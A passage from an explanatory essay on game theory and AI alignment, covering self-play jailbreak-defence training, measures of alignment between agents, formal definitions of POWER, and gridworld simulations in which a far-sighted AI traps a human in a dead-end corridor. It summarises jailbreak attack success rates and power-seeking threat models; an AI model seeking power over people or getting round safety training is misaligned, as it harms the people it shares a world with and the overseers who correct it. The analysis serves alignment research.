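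Liu and colleagues prove that if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender's reply to every possible prompt is safe according to the reward model. The proof assumes that a plain refusal scores zero. Since the defender can always refuse, its average score at equilibrium cannot be below zero. If any prompt led to a negative score, the attacker could send it every time and push the average below zero, contradicting that bound. The guarantee depends on the reward model's accuracy and applies only at equilibrium, which they acknowledge is hard to reach exactly. Their actual training also rewards correct formatting and keeping the original intent of a request, which are not part of the simple zero-sum game.

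The most informative comparison is between the self-play model and a defender trained on a fixed set of attacks. In the tests on Qwen2.5-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, both also received some supervised training to preserve their conversational ability. On one benchmark of disguised harmful requests, attacks succeeded 74 per cent of the time against the original model, 51 per cent against the defender trained on fixed attacks and 37 per cent against the self-play model. On another benchmark, attacks succeeded against the two trained models at nearly the same rate, 10.4 and 10.6 per cent. The defender trained on fixed attacks had quickly become almost perfect at resisting them, much as Littman's soccer players did against a random opponent.

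Training an attacker against a fixed defender caused a similar problem. The attacker used a single tactic in 86 per cent of its attacks, while no tactic made up more than 30 per cent of attacks in self-play.

In the 2025 talk, Jaques cited up to 95 per cent fewer harmful outputs with only 5 per cent more refusals. The 95 per cent is close to the best result on any single benchmark. For the four models that already had standard safety training, refusal of harmful requests improved by an average of 33 to 45 per cent. Attackers who adapted over several turns of conversation still succeeded against the 14-billion-parameter model in 66 per cent of cases, down from 76. Self-play took 44 to 48 per cent longer than training on fixed attacks, but the difference disappeared once both included the supervised training.

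These results support Jaques's claim about users who try to break a model's safeguards. She also blames static training for manipulation and for the way language models distort people's writing. But a zero-sum game is a poor model of those problems, because a person who asks for help with an essay is not trying to make the assistant fail. Self-play also accounts for users' adaptation only during training. Afterwards the model is fixed again, and people can keep looking for weaknesses in it.

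### Thermostats, markets, learners and copies

A thermostat reacts to everything a robot does to the temperature of a room, yet a fixed-behaviour model handles it perfectly well. Its rule is simple and known, and the state only has to record the temperature and the setting. Dobrev makes the same point about a vacuum cleaner, which has no hidden complexity that would make it worth separating from the rest of the world. (There is a causal test for whether such a device is an agent, but the reduction works either way.)

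Whether a participant in a market can treat the price as given depends largely on its size. A household that buys electricity can, because its own purchases hardly affect the price. A large seller cannot, and Trivedi and colleagues cite pricing algorithms that learned, without communicating, to keep prices above the competitive level. They also cite work on electricity grids in which many devices respond to the same price signal, switching on together and withdrawing together when the price spikes. A model that treats the price as fixed may be badly wrong for the devices as a group, even if it is accurate for each one.

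A person who learns is harder to treat as part of the environment. According to *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017), single-agent methods are enough as long as the other agents do not learn, even if they act at random. In principle, a learner with a fixed learning rule can also be treated as part of the environment, because what it has learned is a kind of memory that an analyst can add to the state. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the agents' changing policies as a Markov chain, in which the current policies determine the probabilities of the next ones. But nobody knows a person's learning rule or can observe everything it depends on, and learners that adapt to each other are even harder to treat this way.

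How much another agent's adaptation matters depends on the period under study. Trivedi and colleagues cite research in which habitual users of satellite navigation formed weaker mental maps than people who found their own way. An analyst of a single journey can treat a driver's sense of direction as fixed, but over ten years it may change, partly because of the navigation system. Experimenters can also freeze a simulated human's policy so that the human can be treated exactly as part of the environment, but their results then apply to a human who never adapts.

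Many copies of one model raise a different difficulty. The reduction holds the other policies fixed while one changes, whereas a software update changes every copy at once. Suppose the resident's place at the charger goes to a second robot with the same software, and both robots always stay away, for 0.4 each. With the other robot fixed, going looks better, because it pays 1. If the developer then updates both, they collide every day and get 0. If both must use the same policy and go with probability p, each expects

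p(1 − p) + 0.4(1 − p)

which is highest at p = 0.3, where it comes to 0.49. This is not a Nash equilibrium, because either robot could get 0.7 by always going while the other kept to 0.3. The fixed-behaviour model answers a question about changing one robot, but the developer's decision is about both.

Copies can also invalidate the averaging formula. The formula multiplies the other agents' separate probabilities, which assumes that they act independently in each state. That assumption fails if the copies communicate, or if they all react in the same way to something the state leaves out. Multiplying their probabilities can then greatly underestimate the chance that they all do the same thing at once.

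## Differing goals and the power of each player

A fixed-behaviour model leaves out the other players' goals as well as their choices. An analyst who knows those goals can easily add them, because a stochastic game already has a reward function for each player. Usually the analyst is unsure of the goals and has to describe how likely each possible one is.

Suppose the payoff for staying away from the charger is 0.2 on urgent days, when the battery is nearly flat, and 0.6 on relaxed days, for both the robot and the resident. Half of each player's days are urgent. How often both need the charger at once depends on how their urgent days are related. These days may be independent. They may always coincide, because cold nights drain both batteries, or never coincide, because the robot works hardest on days when the resident leaves her bicycle at home. The table shows what happens if each player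 goes to the charger only on its own urgent days.

| Urgent days | Days on which they collide | Average payoff for each | Is each policy a best response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 25 per cent | 0.55 | Yes |
| Always coincide | 50 per cent | 0.3 | No |
| Never coincide | None | 0.8 | Yes |

The analyst therefore needs a joint distribution, which gives a probability to every combination of reward functions. Separate distributions for the robot's goals and the resident's goals would be the same in all three rows.

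### Shared and opposed goals

In a common-payoff game, every outcome gives all players the same reward. In a constant-sum game, the players' rewards add up to the same number c in every outcome, so with two players, whatever one gains the other loses. A zero-sum game is a constant-sum game with c = 0. The original charger game is neither common-payoff nor constant-sum. The total rewards in its four outcomes are 0, 1.4, 1.4 and 0.8.

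In *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (2021), a project that Turner supervised, Stavrianos puts common-payoff games at one end of a spectrum, as perfect alignment, and constant-sum games at the other, as maximal misalignment. This is right for two players. With three or more, a constant sum no longer implies that all the players are opposed, because two of them can agree about everything at a third's expense. Any game can be made constant-sum by adding a bystander who makes no choices and whose payoff is a constant minus everyone else's total, and this leaves the original players no more opposed than before.

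### Measures of alignment

Most real cases lie between the extremes. In a two-player game, an obvious way to measure where is the correlation between the players' rewards across the outcomes. It is 1 if the payoffs are common and −1 if they have a constant sum, provided they vary. For the charger game, with the four outcomes weighted equally, it is about 0.29.

Two players' goals can be highly correlated and still conflict seriously. Suppose an AI assistant can bring about any of 101 outcomes. Fifty are worth 9 to both the assistant and its user, and another fifty are worth 1 to both. The last is worth 10 to the assistant and 0 to the user. The correlation is 0.97, but the assistant's best outcome is the user's worst, and a capable assistant will choose it. The correlation is high because it gives all 101 outcomes equal weight, even though only the one the assistant chooses will happen.

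Turner asked other researchers in 2021 how to quantify alignment between two players and raised similar doubts about correlation. Correlation depends partly on outcomes that no sensible player would bring about. It is also symmetric, although one player may serve the other's interests without getting the same in return.

Correlation does have the advantage that a change of units doesn't affect it. Doubling all of one player's payoffs, or adding 5 to each, leaves the same policies best for that player, so the player's choices don't change. But it can change any measure that adds or compares payoffs across players. For example, a zero-sum game is no longer even constant-sum after one player's payoffs are doubled, although both players behave exactly as before.

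In June 2021 Stavrianos, again working with Turner, tried to define alignment through attainable utility, meaning the payoffs that players could reach. The starting point is a pair of inequalities, where uᵢ(a) is player i's payoff from the joint action a:

Σᵢ uᵢ(a) ≤ maxₐ Σᵢ uᵢ(a) ≤ Σᵢ maxₐ uᵢ(a)

On the left is the total that the players actually get. In the middle is the best total they could get together, and on the right is what the total would be if each could somehow have its own favourite outcome at the same time. The first gap measures poor coordination. The second measures conflict, and Stavrianos took its negative as the alignment score:

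α = maxₐ Σᵢ uᵢ(a) − Σᵢ maxₐ uᵢ(a)

In the charger game, the best total is 1.4 and the players' highest individual payoffs add up to 2, so α = −0.6. If both players receive the sum of the two payoffs as a common reward, α rises to 0, its highest possible value. The robot and the resident can still collide, but all of the resulting loss is then in the first gap. Splitting the loss this way separates miscoordination from conflict, which correlation doesn't do.

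But α depends on units, and it becomes −6 if the analyst counts the charger payoffs in tenths. It is also sensitive to far-fetched outcomes, as Stavrianos acknowledged. Adding a tiny chance that one player wins a lottery can change α drastically, even if the rest of the game stays the same. And α is only −1 for the assistant with 101 outcomes, in a game whose best total is 18.

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, answered Turner's question with a measure of behaviour. Hold the resident's policy fixed and find the worst and the best that the robot could do for her. The robot's alignment with her is then

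(her actual expected payoff − the worst) / (the best − the worst)

This measure does not depend on units and need not be symmetric. At the charger's mixed equilibrium, where each goes with probability 0.6, the resident expects 0.4. The robot could have given her anything from 0.16 to 0.76, so it scores 0.4. At the equilibrium where she always goes and the robot always stays, the robot scores 1, although it stays only because a collision would leave it 0.4 worse off. At the remaining equilibrium, the robot always goes and she always stays, so nothing the robot does affects her payoff and its score is 0/0, which is undefined. The measure therefore rates how good the robot's behaviour is for her in one situation, but it is weak evidence of whether their goals agree.

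### Separating alignment from capability

Part of the problem is that a single number is used to measure both what the players want and how well they play. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) uses four measures instead. In a delegation game, several people (the principals) each hand over their decisions to their own AI agent, and only the agents act. Each principal and each agent has its own payoff function, so the same strategies define one game for the agents and another for the principals.

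In their example, two self-driving cars choose between the autobahn, worth 6 to a car, and a beachfront road, worth 2. If both choose the same road, congestion reduces the value to each car by 3 on the autobahn or 2 by the beach. The autobahn is the better choice whatever the other car does, so both take it and get 3 each. This is a failure of cooperation, because splitting up would give them an average of 4. If the first car's passenger would have preferred the sea view, it is also a failure of control.

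To compare goals, Sourbut and colleagues first remove the units. They shift each payoff function by a constant and divide it by its overall size, so that two functions come out identical exactly when they represent the same preferences. The four measures, each running from 0 to 1, are then:

- **Individual alignment** is 1 minus half the distance between the normalised payoff functions of an agent and its principal. It is 1 for identical preferences and 0 for opposite ones.
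- **Individual capability** is the share of the payoff range open to an agent, given what the others do, that it manages to obtain. (This is Kosoy's ratio, applied to a player's own choices and own payoff.)
- **Collective alignment** measures how close the agents' goals are to the goal of maximising their average payoff, with more weight on agents whose payoffs vary more.
- **Collective capability** measures how far the agents get from the worst Nash equilibrium towards the best attainable average, with an allowance for individual mistakes.

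With the normalisation from their experiments, which subtracts the mean and divides by the Euclidean length, the charger game has a collective alignment of about 0.41. That number depends only on the payoff table, while collective capability depends on how the players play. Collective capability is 0 if they play the mixed equilibrium, which gives an average payoff of 0.4, and 1 if they take turns, which gives an average payoff of 0.7.

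Sourbut and colleagues prove that the four measures are independent, in that whatever values any three of them take, there is a game in which the fourth takes any given value. They also prove that in some games every agent perfectly serves its principal and collective alignment is arbitrarily close to 1, yet the only equilibrium is almost as bad as possible.

The traveller's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory, shows how players with nearly the same goals can still reach a bad outcome. Two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. If the numbers match, both receive that amount. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number receives that number plus 2, and the other receives the lower number minus 2. Their payoffs never differ by more than 4, so they agree almost completely about which outcomes are good, and both would be happy with 100 each. But each gains by naming one less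 than the other, and the only equilibrium is for both to name 2 and receive 2.

Perfect scores on individual alignment and on both kinds of capability don't guarantee the best average payoff for the principals either. Sourbut and colleagues show that the result will be Pareto-optimal, meaning no principal could do better without another doing worse. But the average may not be the highest possible, because normalising the payoffs removes information about how strongly each party feels. If one agent's payoffs are ten times its principal's and another's are equal to its principal's, agents that cooperate perfectly will favour the first principal. To guarantee the best average, the ratio of the agent's payoffs to the principal's must also be the same for every pair, a condition Sourbut and colleagues call calibration.

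Their main theorem puts an upper limit on how far the principals' average payoff can fall below the best attainable average. The limit rises as individual alignment or either kind of capability falls. Collective alignment limits a different gap, between the best attainable average and the average if everyone had their favourite outcome. This second gap is Stavrianos's α with its sign reversed, divided by the number of players. Such limits can be very loose. The assistant with 101 outcomes has an individual alignment of 0.88 with its user, but the theorem's upper limit on the user's loss is about 20, on a scale from 0 to 9.

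In simulated games with about ten outcomes, Sourbut and colleagues varied one measure at a time and held the others at 0.9. The principals' welfare rose with every measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attributed to the ease of coordinating in such small games. Alignment was also much easier to estimate from data. To estimate capabilities, an observer has to know what the agents could have achieved instead and see them acting both alone and together.

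*Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) uses a coarser measure that suits large populations. It defines misalignment as the probability that two agents picked at random have incompatible goals. Ten people split evenly between two incompatible goals score 0.56. In a large population spread evenly over k incompatible goals, the score approaches (k − 1)/k. The score is calculated separately for each problem area, since a single overall score would hide cases where two agents are closely aligned in one area and at odds in another. But the analyst must supply the degree of conflict between each pair of goals. In the charger example, this depends on circumstances, because a second charger would end the conflict without changing what anyone wants.

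### POWER for a single player

Alignment measures compare what players want. How much each of them could get is a separate matter, and POWER, the measure that Turner and colleagues use in their theorems about power-seeking, concerns this. For a single agent in an MDP whose rewards depend only on the state, Turner and colleagues define it as

POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E_{R∼D}[ V*_R(s, γ) − R(s) ]

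Here D is a distribution over reward functions, and V*_R(s, γ) is the best value the agent can achieve from state s if its reward function is R. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent can't change which state it is already in. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts the discounted sum of future rewards into an average per step.

Suppose D gives each state a reward drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1. An agent switched off for good can only collect the reward of the "off" state, so its POWER is 1/2. An agent that can settle permanently in either its current state or one other state has a POWER of 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two draws.

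A state's POWER depends on D, the distribution over reward functions. If D contained only a function that rewards being switched off, the "off" state would have the highest POWER. The theorems' comparison between states with more and fewer options holds for most distributions, but each POWER value is specific to one D.

### POWER among several players

How well a player can do depends on the other players who can affect the outcome. Turner's first idea was that power might be the ability to enforce your will against everyone else's best efforts. On this view, a player's power is the payoff it can guarantee even if all the others try to minimize it.

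The worst-case definition would give the robot and the resident in the charger example the same power in every situation, the 0.4 that each can guarantee by staying home. Their power would be the same whether the robot stood aside or blocked the charger every morning. Tarsney's deferential friends would have no power over their pizza order, because the calculation replaces them with friends who reject everything. Much of people's power consists of others' willingness to go along with them, and the worst-case definition leaves this out. The worst case is still useful for showing what a player can guarantee, but it describes the player's actual position poorly.

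Stavrianos illustrates the alternatives with a team project. Your teammates might do everything you want, or they might sabotage everything you try. More typically, they pursue their own goals, which partly overlap with yours. What you can achieve depends on how they act, so the definition has to include their actual policies.

The formal setting is a Bayesian game, which has three steps:

1. Chance draws a type tᵢ for each player i from a joint distribution that all players know. Each player sees its own type.
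2. All players choose their actions at the same time. Player i's policy σᵢ gives the probabilities of its actions for each type it might have.
3. Player i receives the reward rᵢ(tᵢ, a), which depends on its own type and on the joint action a.

Let fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) be the reward that player i expects from action aᵢ when its type is tᵢ and the others follow their policies σ₋ᵢ. This expectation covers both the others' types, given what tᵢ reveals about them, and any randomness in their actions. Then

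POWER(i, σ) = E_{tᵢ}[ max_{aᵢ} fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) ]

A player's POWER is the best expected reward it could achieve for each of its possible goals, averaged over those goals, with everyone else's policies held fixed. The player's own policy doesn't appear in the formula, so someone who plays badly has as much POWER as someone who plays well in the same position.

In the example of urgent and relaxed days, suppose the robot goes to the charger only on its own urgent days. If its urgent days are independent of the resident's, going is worth 0.5 to her on any day. She does best to go on her urgent days, for 0.5, and stay home on her relaxed days, for 0.6, so her POWER is 0.55. If their urgent days never coincide, she can get 1 on urgent days and 0.6 on relaxed ones, so her POWER is 0.8. If their urgent days always coincide, she can stay home on urgent days for 0.2 and have the charger to herself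 on relaxed days for 1, so her POWER is 0.6. Her POWER in this last case is still 0.6 even if she goes on urgent days and stays home on relaxed ones, which averages only 0.3, because POWER measures the most she could get.

### The constant-sum theorem

Stavrianos proves one theorem about this definition. Suppose the players' rewards add up to c for every combination of types and actions. Then for any strategy profile σ,

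Σᵢ POWER(i, σ) ≥ c,

and the two sides are equal exactly when σ is a Nash equilibrium.

The proof is short. Take a player i with type tᵢ. The best of its actions is worth at least as much as the average over the actions that its policy actually chooses:

max_{aᵢ} fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) ≥ E_{aᵢ∼σᵢ(tᵢ)}[ fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) ]

Averaging over types turns the left side into the player's POWER and the right side into the reward it actually expects. Adding up over all players gives

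Σᵢ POWER(i, σ) ≥ Σᵢ E[ rᵢ(tᵢ, a) ] = E[ Σᵢ rᵢ(tᵢ, a) ] = c

The two sides are equal only if the first inequality is an equality for every player and every type that can occur. This means that no player of any type could do better by changing its action, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium in a Bayesian game. ∎

In matching pennies, the simplest test, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins 1 if the coins agree, the mismatcher wins 1 if they differ, and the loser gets 0, so the payoffs always sum to 1. If both always show heads, the matcher gets 1, and the mismatcher gets 0 but could get 1 by switching to tails. Each therefore has a POWER of 1, and the sum is 2. In the game's only equilibrium, both choose at random with equal probabilities. Neither can then expect more than 1/2 whatever it does, so the sum of their POWER is 1.

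The extra 1 in the first case is the mismatcher's missed opportunity. The sum counts it twice because the matcher is winning it and the mismatcher could win it instead. Stavrianos gives the example of a chess game between two beginners, in which a perfect player could take over either side and win.

The proof uses the constant-sum assumption only in its last step. In any game, total POWER equals the total expected reward plus the sum of what each player could gain by changing only its own policy. At an equilibrium, no player can gain this way, so each player's POWER equals its expected reward.

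### What the theorem implies about competition

Stavrianos reads the theorem as a sign of "power-scarcity". As agents become more capable, they miss fewer opportunities, total POWER shrinks towards the constant, and one player's gain has to come from another. This would fit Turner's earlier conjecture that agents start to fight over resources once they are advanced enough.

The theorem supports this only for the end point. Before then, better play by one player can increase the total, because a player that learns to exploit another's habit may become easier to exploit. Suppose that in matching pennies the mismatcher shows heads 60 per cent of the time and the matcher chooses evenly. The matcher's POWER is 0.6 and the mismatcher's is 0.5, a total of 1.1. The matcher then notices the pattern and shows heads every time, which raises its winnings from 0.5 to 0.6. But it is now completely predictable,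 so the mismatcher's POWER rises to 1 and the total to 1.6.

In the opposite case, where all players have identical rewards, Stavrianos suspected that the sum of their POWERs equals the sum of what each could achieve in the best case. As worded, this fails for some strategy profiles, including some equilibria. In the version of the charger game with a common reward, the best case is 1.4 for each player, but if each goes with probability 0.3, neither can get more than 0.98 by changing its policy alone. Players with identical rewards can therefore have less POWER than they would with better coordination.

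The theorem also depends on the units in which each player's reward is measured. Doubling the matcher's payoffs does not change how the players play matching pennies, but the payoffs no longer have a constant sum, and the POWERs at equilibrium add up to 1.5. "Total POWER" is meaningful only if the analyst has a reason to measure the players' rewards on one scale.

Turner himself raises a different caution in a note on his later republication of Stavrianos's post, where he calls it a misconception to treat reward functions as specifying an AI system's goals. Rewards adjust the system a little at each training step, and the system need not end up pursuing them. The theorem still holds, because it takes rᵢ to be whatever player i is pursuing, but an analyst can't simply copy rᵢ from the reward function in the training code.

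### Is the result obvious?

A researcher who posts as adamShimi commented on Stavrianos's post that it seemed to cleanly formalize something he already found obvious, that better play in a zero-sum game leaves the other players less room to get what they want. Neither the definition nor the theorem gave him new insight.

Turner replied that he hadn't found it obvious at all. He had thought about power among several agents for some time without arriving at this definition, and he did not believe the theorem when Stavrianos first proposed it. He had expected the POWERs to have a constant sum in every strategy profile of a constant-sum game. He was excited to be able to prove an intuitive claim about unaligned agents using the same notion of power he had used for single agents.

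After rereading the proof, adamShimi became somewhat more positive. He admitted he had missed, on his first reading, the effect of holding everyone else fixed while each player in turn looks for its best action. Another commenter remained uneasy that everyone has more power when everyone plays badly, and suggested counting only each player's share of the total. Turner thought the intuition was wrong and the formal result reflected something real.

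The inequality is indeed elementary, since a maximum is always at least an average. The definition is the more substantial contribution, but adamShimi also identified its drawback. The analyst has to know the other players' policies before calculating anyone's POWER, which the worst-case definition doesn't require.

### Which equilibrium?

The natural way to supply the missing policies is to assume an equilibrium. In a two-player constant-sum game this works well, because every equilibrium gives a player the same expected payoff and therefore the same POWER. The charger game, with its original payoffs, has three equilibria that disagree:

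| Equilibrium | Robot's POWER | Resident's POWER | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot stays, resident goes | 0.4 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Robot goes, resident stays | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Each goes with probability 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The resident's best achievable payoff is 1 if the robot always stays home and 0.4 in the other two cases, even though the payoff table and both players' goals and options are the same in all three. Her POWER is therefore undefined until the equilibrium is specified. Adding a bystander to make the sum constant would not help. The three POWERs would always add up to c, but hers would still be either 1 or 0.4.

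An analyst could report the whole range, from 0.4 to 1, or only the lowest value, which in this game equals the resident's worst-case guarantee. The resident could not learn from either whether she will be able to charge her bicycle. If the robot is already in use, the analyst can work out her POWER from its observed behaviour, since the definition accepts any strategy profile and doesn't require an equilibrium. Before deployment, the analyst has no behaviour to observe and has to assume which strategies the two will adopt. That assumption determines the resident's POWER as much as the payoffs do.

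Holding the robot's policy fixed also leaves out how the robot came to have that policy. Turner mentioned the driver in Chicken who tears off the steering wheel, leaving the other driver no choice but to swerve. He regarded this as a real kind of power, gained by committing first, but left it outside the definition. At the charger, if the manufacturer announces that the robot will go every morning no matter what, the resident's best response is to stay home. The formula correctly gives her a POWER of 0.4, but it would give the same value if the robot would have backed down after a single collision.

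Specifying which player adapts to the other can remove the ambiguity. Later gridworld experiments did this by first training a simulated human, then training an AI against the human's finished policy.

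## Computing human power in a world shared with an AI

Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, avoided the choice among equilibria in a series of small gridworld simulations with one human and one AI. (The second name is Simon Suo's username.) Their procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a pair of reward functions, R_H for the human and R_A for the AI, from a joint distribution.
2. Have the AI act at random, and find the human's optimal policy π_H under those conditions.
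3. Freeze π_H, and find the AI's optimal policy π_A against it.
4. For every starting state, work out what each player gets when the two follow these policies.

Averaging over many draws gives each player's POWER:

POWER_H(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[ V_H(s; π_H, π_A) − R_H(s) ]

POWER_A(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[ V_A(s; π_H, π_A) − R_A(s) ]

(Their main text subtracts R_A in the human's formula as well, evidently by mistake. The slip doesn't change the averages, because both rewards average 1/2 in every state.)

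The order of the steps represents a difference in speed. People hardly change in the time a much faster AI needs to learn, so the AI can treat their behaviour as fixed. But this also means that the human can't adapt. They learn before the AI becomes capable and then keep the same policy, however badly it works. The AI's POWER is still the most it could get, as in the earlier definitions, but the human's POWER is only what an outdated policy gets. A person who adjusted to π_A would do at least as well.

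The charger example shows how much depends on the second step. Suppose the robot at first goes to the charger on a random half of all days. The resident expects 0.5 from going and 0.4 from staying at home, so she learns to go every day. The robot then does best to stay away, which leaves her with 1 and the robot with 0.4. The procedure is meant to represent a dominant AI, yet here it gives the resident the advantage of committing first. If the robot had gone on 70 per cent of days at first, she would have learned to stay at home, and the robot would then have gone to the charger every day. The AI's initial policy therefore determines which equilibrium is reached. Harris and simonsdsuo report, from early tests only, that the choice of this policy affected their results fairly strongly.

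### Results on a grid and in a maze

The first experiments with two players used a 3 × 3 grid. Each player could stand on any cell, including the one the other player was on, which gives 9 × 9 = 81 joint states. Each player's reward in each joint state was a random number between 0 and 1. The researchers then calculated the correlation between the two players' POWERs across the 81 states.

With identical reward functions, the correlation between the players' POWERs was 1. The human's POWER was even slightly higher with the AI in the centre and the human in a corner (0.921) than the other way round (0.914), because the AI made better use of the central position on the human's behalf. With independent reward functions, the correlation fell to about −0.5, so positions that were good for one player tended to be bad for the other. Harris and simonsdsuo call this "instrumental misalignment-by-default".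 They tested how much agreement would remove it by giving the players identical reward functions in some fraction of the draws and independent ones in the rest. The correlation between the POWERs reached zero when the correlation between the rewards was about 0.2, though that threshold is specific to this way of mixing the two cases.

The next experiments used a maze of 31 cells, with independent rewards throughout. In one version the players could share a cell, which gave 961 joint states. In the other they could not, which left 930 joint states and meant that each player could block the other. The table gives the correlation between the players' POWERs.

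| Discount factor | Players can share a cell | Players cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (short-sighted) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 (far-sighted) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Forbidding the players to overlap made short-sighted players less opposed and far-sighted players more opposed. Being adjacent is now bad for both short-sighted players, because each blocks one of the other's next moves. In one state, with the AI beside the human in a corridor, the new rule lowered the human's POWER from 0.680 to 0.640. States like this raise the correlation between the two players' POWER.

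A far-sighted AI can use the rule against the human. The maze has a dead-end corridor at the upper right, and an AI that reaches its entrance first can trap the human inside. The human's POWER was much lower in the two cells where this could happen, and the AI's POWER was highest when the human stood in them. As the discount factor increased, this pattern appeared rather suddenly, somewhere above 0.9.

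### Where the conflict comes from

Oddly, players with unrelated goals are opposed in this model even when neither can touch or block the other. This happens because each player has a separate random reward for every joint position, so when the AI moves, the value of every cell the human might step to changes. A footnote by Harris and simonsdsuo mentions this indirect interaction, and a smaller example shows that it can account for the whole pattern.

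Suppose both players care only about the next step. The human can move to either of two cells. The AI may have one or two cells available.

- If the AI has one cell, the human compares two random rewards and takes the larger, which averages 0.667. The AI has no choice and averages 0.5.
- If the AI has two cells, the human has learned to pick the cell with the better average over the AI's random moves. Averages of two draws differ less than single draws do, so there is less to gain by choosing between them, and the human gets 0.617. The AI knows where the frozen human will go, takes the better of its two rewards and averages 0.667.

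An extra option for the AI has raised its POWER and lowered the human's, although it did nothing to the human's own options.

Now suppose that each player's reward depends only on its own cell, x for the human and y for the AI, and that neither can block the other. The AI's actions then don't affect the human's reward, so the policy that was optimal against a random AI is optimal against any AI, and the human's POWER is a function of x alone, f(x). Likewise, the AI's POWER is a function of y alone, g(y). Every combination of x and y occurs exactly once among the joint states, so the average of f(x)g(y) over those states is the average of f times the average of g. The correlation between the two players' POWER is therefore exactly zero, however similar or different their reward functions are.

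The grid experiments therefore show that players compete when each cares, for unrelated reasons, about a situation that both of them affect. That condition is common, since people care about what happens in the places they share. But the experiments don't show that two players who care only about their own affairs will compete. Even the blocking in the maze is probably due in part to the joint rewards, because a confined human can't keep moving the AI out of positions that it values. The two researchers describe their results as existence proofs based on anecdotal examples, and hope that others will find settings where the effect disappears.

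### Human power as the AI's objective

In these experiments human power is something an analyst measures from outside. Could it instead be what the AI is trying to increase? Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose exactly that, for a robot that deals with any number of people. Unlike Turner's minimal design, this one requires a detailed representation of other people. The robot's world model must contain:

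- the states, transition probabilities and action sets of a stochastic game between the robot and every person it affects;
- a list of possible goals for each person, where a goal is a set of states that the person might want to bring about;
- μ, what each person expects other people to do, which may reflect social norms;
- π⁰, what each person does out of habit, and ν, the weight of habit in that person's behaviour;
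- β, how reliably the person picks the better action when not acting from habit;
- the robot's public commitments, recorded in the state, which determine the set A_r(s) of actions still open to it.

To predict people's behaviour, the robot randomly draws new goals for them from the lists at each step. It has no beliefs about which goals they actually have.

A person receives a reward of 1 when they reach one of the states in their goal, and 0 otherwise. No state in a goal can lead to another state in the same goal, so the person can receive this reward at most once. The value of a goal is therefore the probability of achieving it, discounted for delay, which puts everyone's values on the same scale from 0 to 1.

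1. The person's own estimate of an action assumes that other people will act as expected and that the robot will take the worst action it has not ruled out:

 Q(s, g, a) = E_μ min_{a_r ∈ A_r(s)} E_{s′}[ U(s′, g) + γV(s′, g) ]

Here U(s′, g) is 1 if s′ belongs to g and 0 otherwise, and V is the average of Q over the person's own actions.

2. The person's predicted policy mixes habit with an imperfect choice of the best action:

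 π(a | s, g) = ν π⁰(a | s, g) + (1 − ν) · exp(βQ(s, g, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ(s, g, b))

3. The robot's policy depends on Q_r(s, a), the long-run value V_r(s′) that it expects in the next state after action a, discounted by γ_r. (Step 7 defines V_r.) The robot favours better actions without always taking the best one:

 π_r(a | s) is proportional to (−Q_r(s, a))^(−β_r)

4. The robot makes its own estimate of the person's chances, Vᵉ(s, g), from everyone's predicted policies and from its own policy:

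 Vᵉ(s, g) = E[ U(s′, g) + γVᵉ(s′, g) ]

5. The person's power, in bits, adds up these chances over all the goals on the list:

 W_h(s) = log₂ X_h(s), where X_h(s) = Σ_g Vᵉ(s, g)^ζ

6. The robot's reward in a state combines the power of all the people:

 U_r(s) = −( Σ_h X_h(s)^(−ξ) )^η

7. The robot's long-run value is this reward plus the average of Q_r over the robot's own policy:

 V_r(s) = U_r(s) + Σ_a π_r(a | s) Q_r(s, a)

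In a small world that never returns to an earlier state, a computer can solve the seven steps by backward induction. It starts from the final states and works backwards, going through the steps in order for each state. Wherever a step refers to the next state s′, the computer has already found the values there. It can compute the people's policies before the robot's plans, because those policies depend only on what the robot has committed to. The result is unique, and as with the frozen human, the order of calculation removes the need to choose an equilibrium.

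In worlds with cycles, the equations can have more than one solution. Heitzig and Potham construct an example with one person, two states and a passive robot that has up to three. A person who expects to keep making good choices values the present good choice more and so makes it more reliably. A pessimist's low expectations are also self-fulfilling. For larger worlds, Heitzig and Potham propose a two-phase method that learns the people's policies and then the robot's, but they are unsure whether the second phase always converges.

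### The metric at the charger

Suppose this objective replaces the robot's old payoffs, and the resident always chooses the best action for her goal. Her possible goals for the morning are that the bicycle gets charged and that it doesn't. Take ζ = 2, the value Heitzig and Potham used in their experiment.

| What the robot does | Chance of "charged" | Chance of "not charged" | X | Power in bits |
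|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commits to staying away | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Stays away without saying so | 1/2 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.32 |
| Commits to going | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the middle row, the resident plans for the worst case. If the robot might turn up, going looks as hopeless as staying when she wants a charged bicycle, so she may as well choose at random. The robot can triple her power by announcing what it was going to do anyway. The calculation assumes that people take such a bleak view of the robot because this gives the robot a reason to make promises and label its buttons. Heitzig and Potham don't claim that the view is realistic.

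The result depends on the list of goals, though. If we split "not charged" into a morning at home and a morning at the charger with the robot in the way, she can have the morning at home whatever the robot does. Her other option is the charged bicycle if the robot commits to staying away, or the encounter with the robot if it commits to going. Her power is 1 bit in both cases because the metric gives an encounter that nobody would want the same weight as a charged bicycle, so the robot no longer has any reason to leave her the charger.

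Heitzig and Potham regard habits and expectations (ν, π⁰ and μ) as the only parts of their world model with much semantic content, but the list of goals seems to have such content too. Heitzig and Potham hope designers can derive the list from the general picture of human goals in language models, and they briefly consider giving more plausible goals more weight. Either would help here, but both bring back some of the information about what people want that the method was designed to avoid.

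### Reliability and fairness

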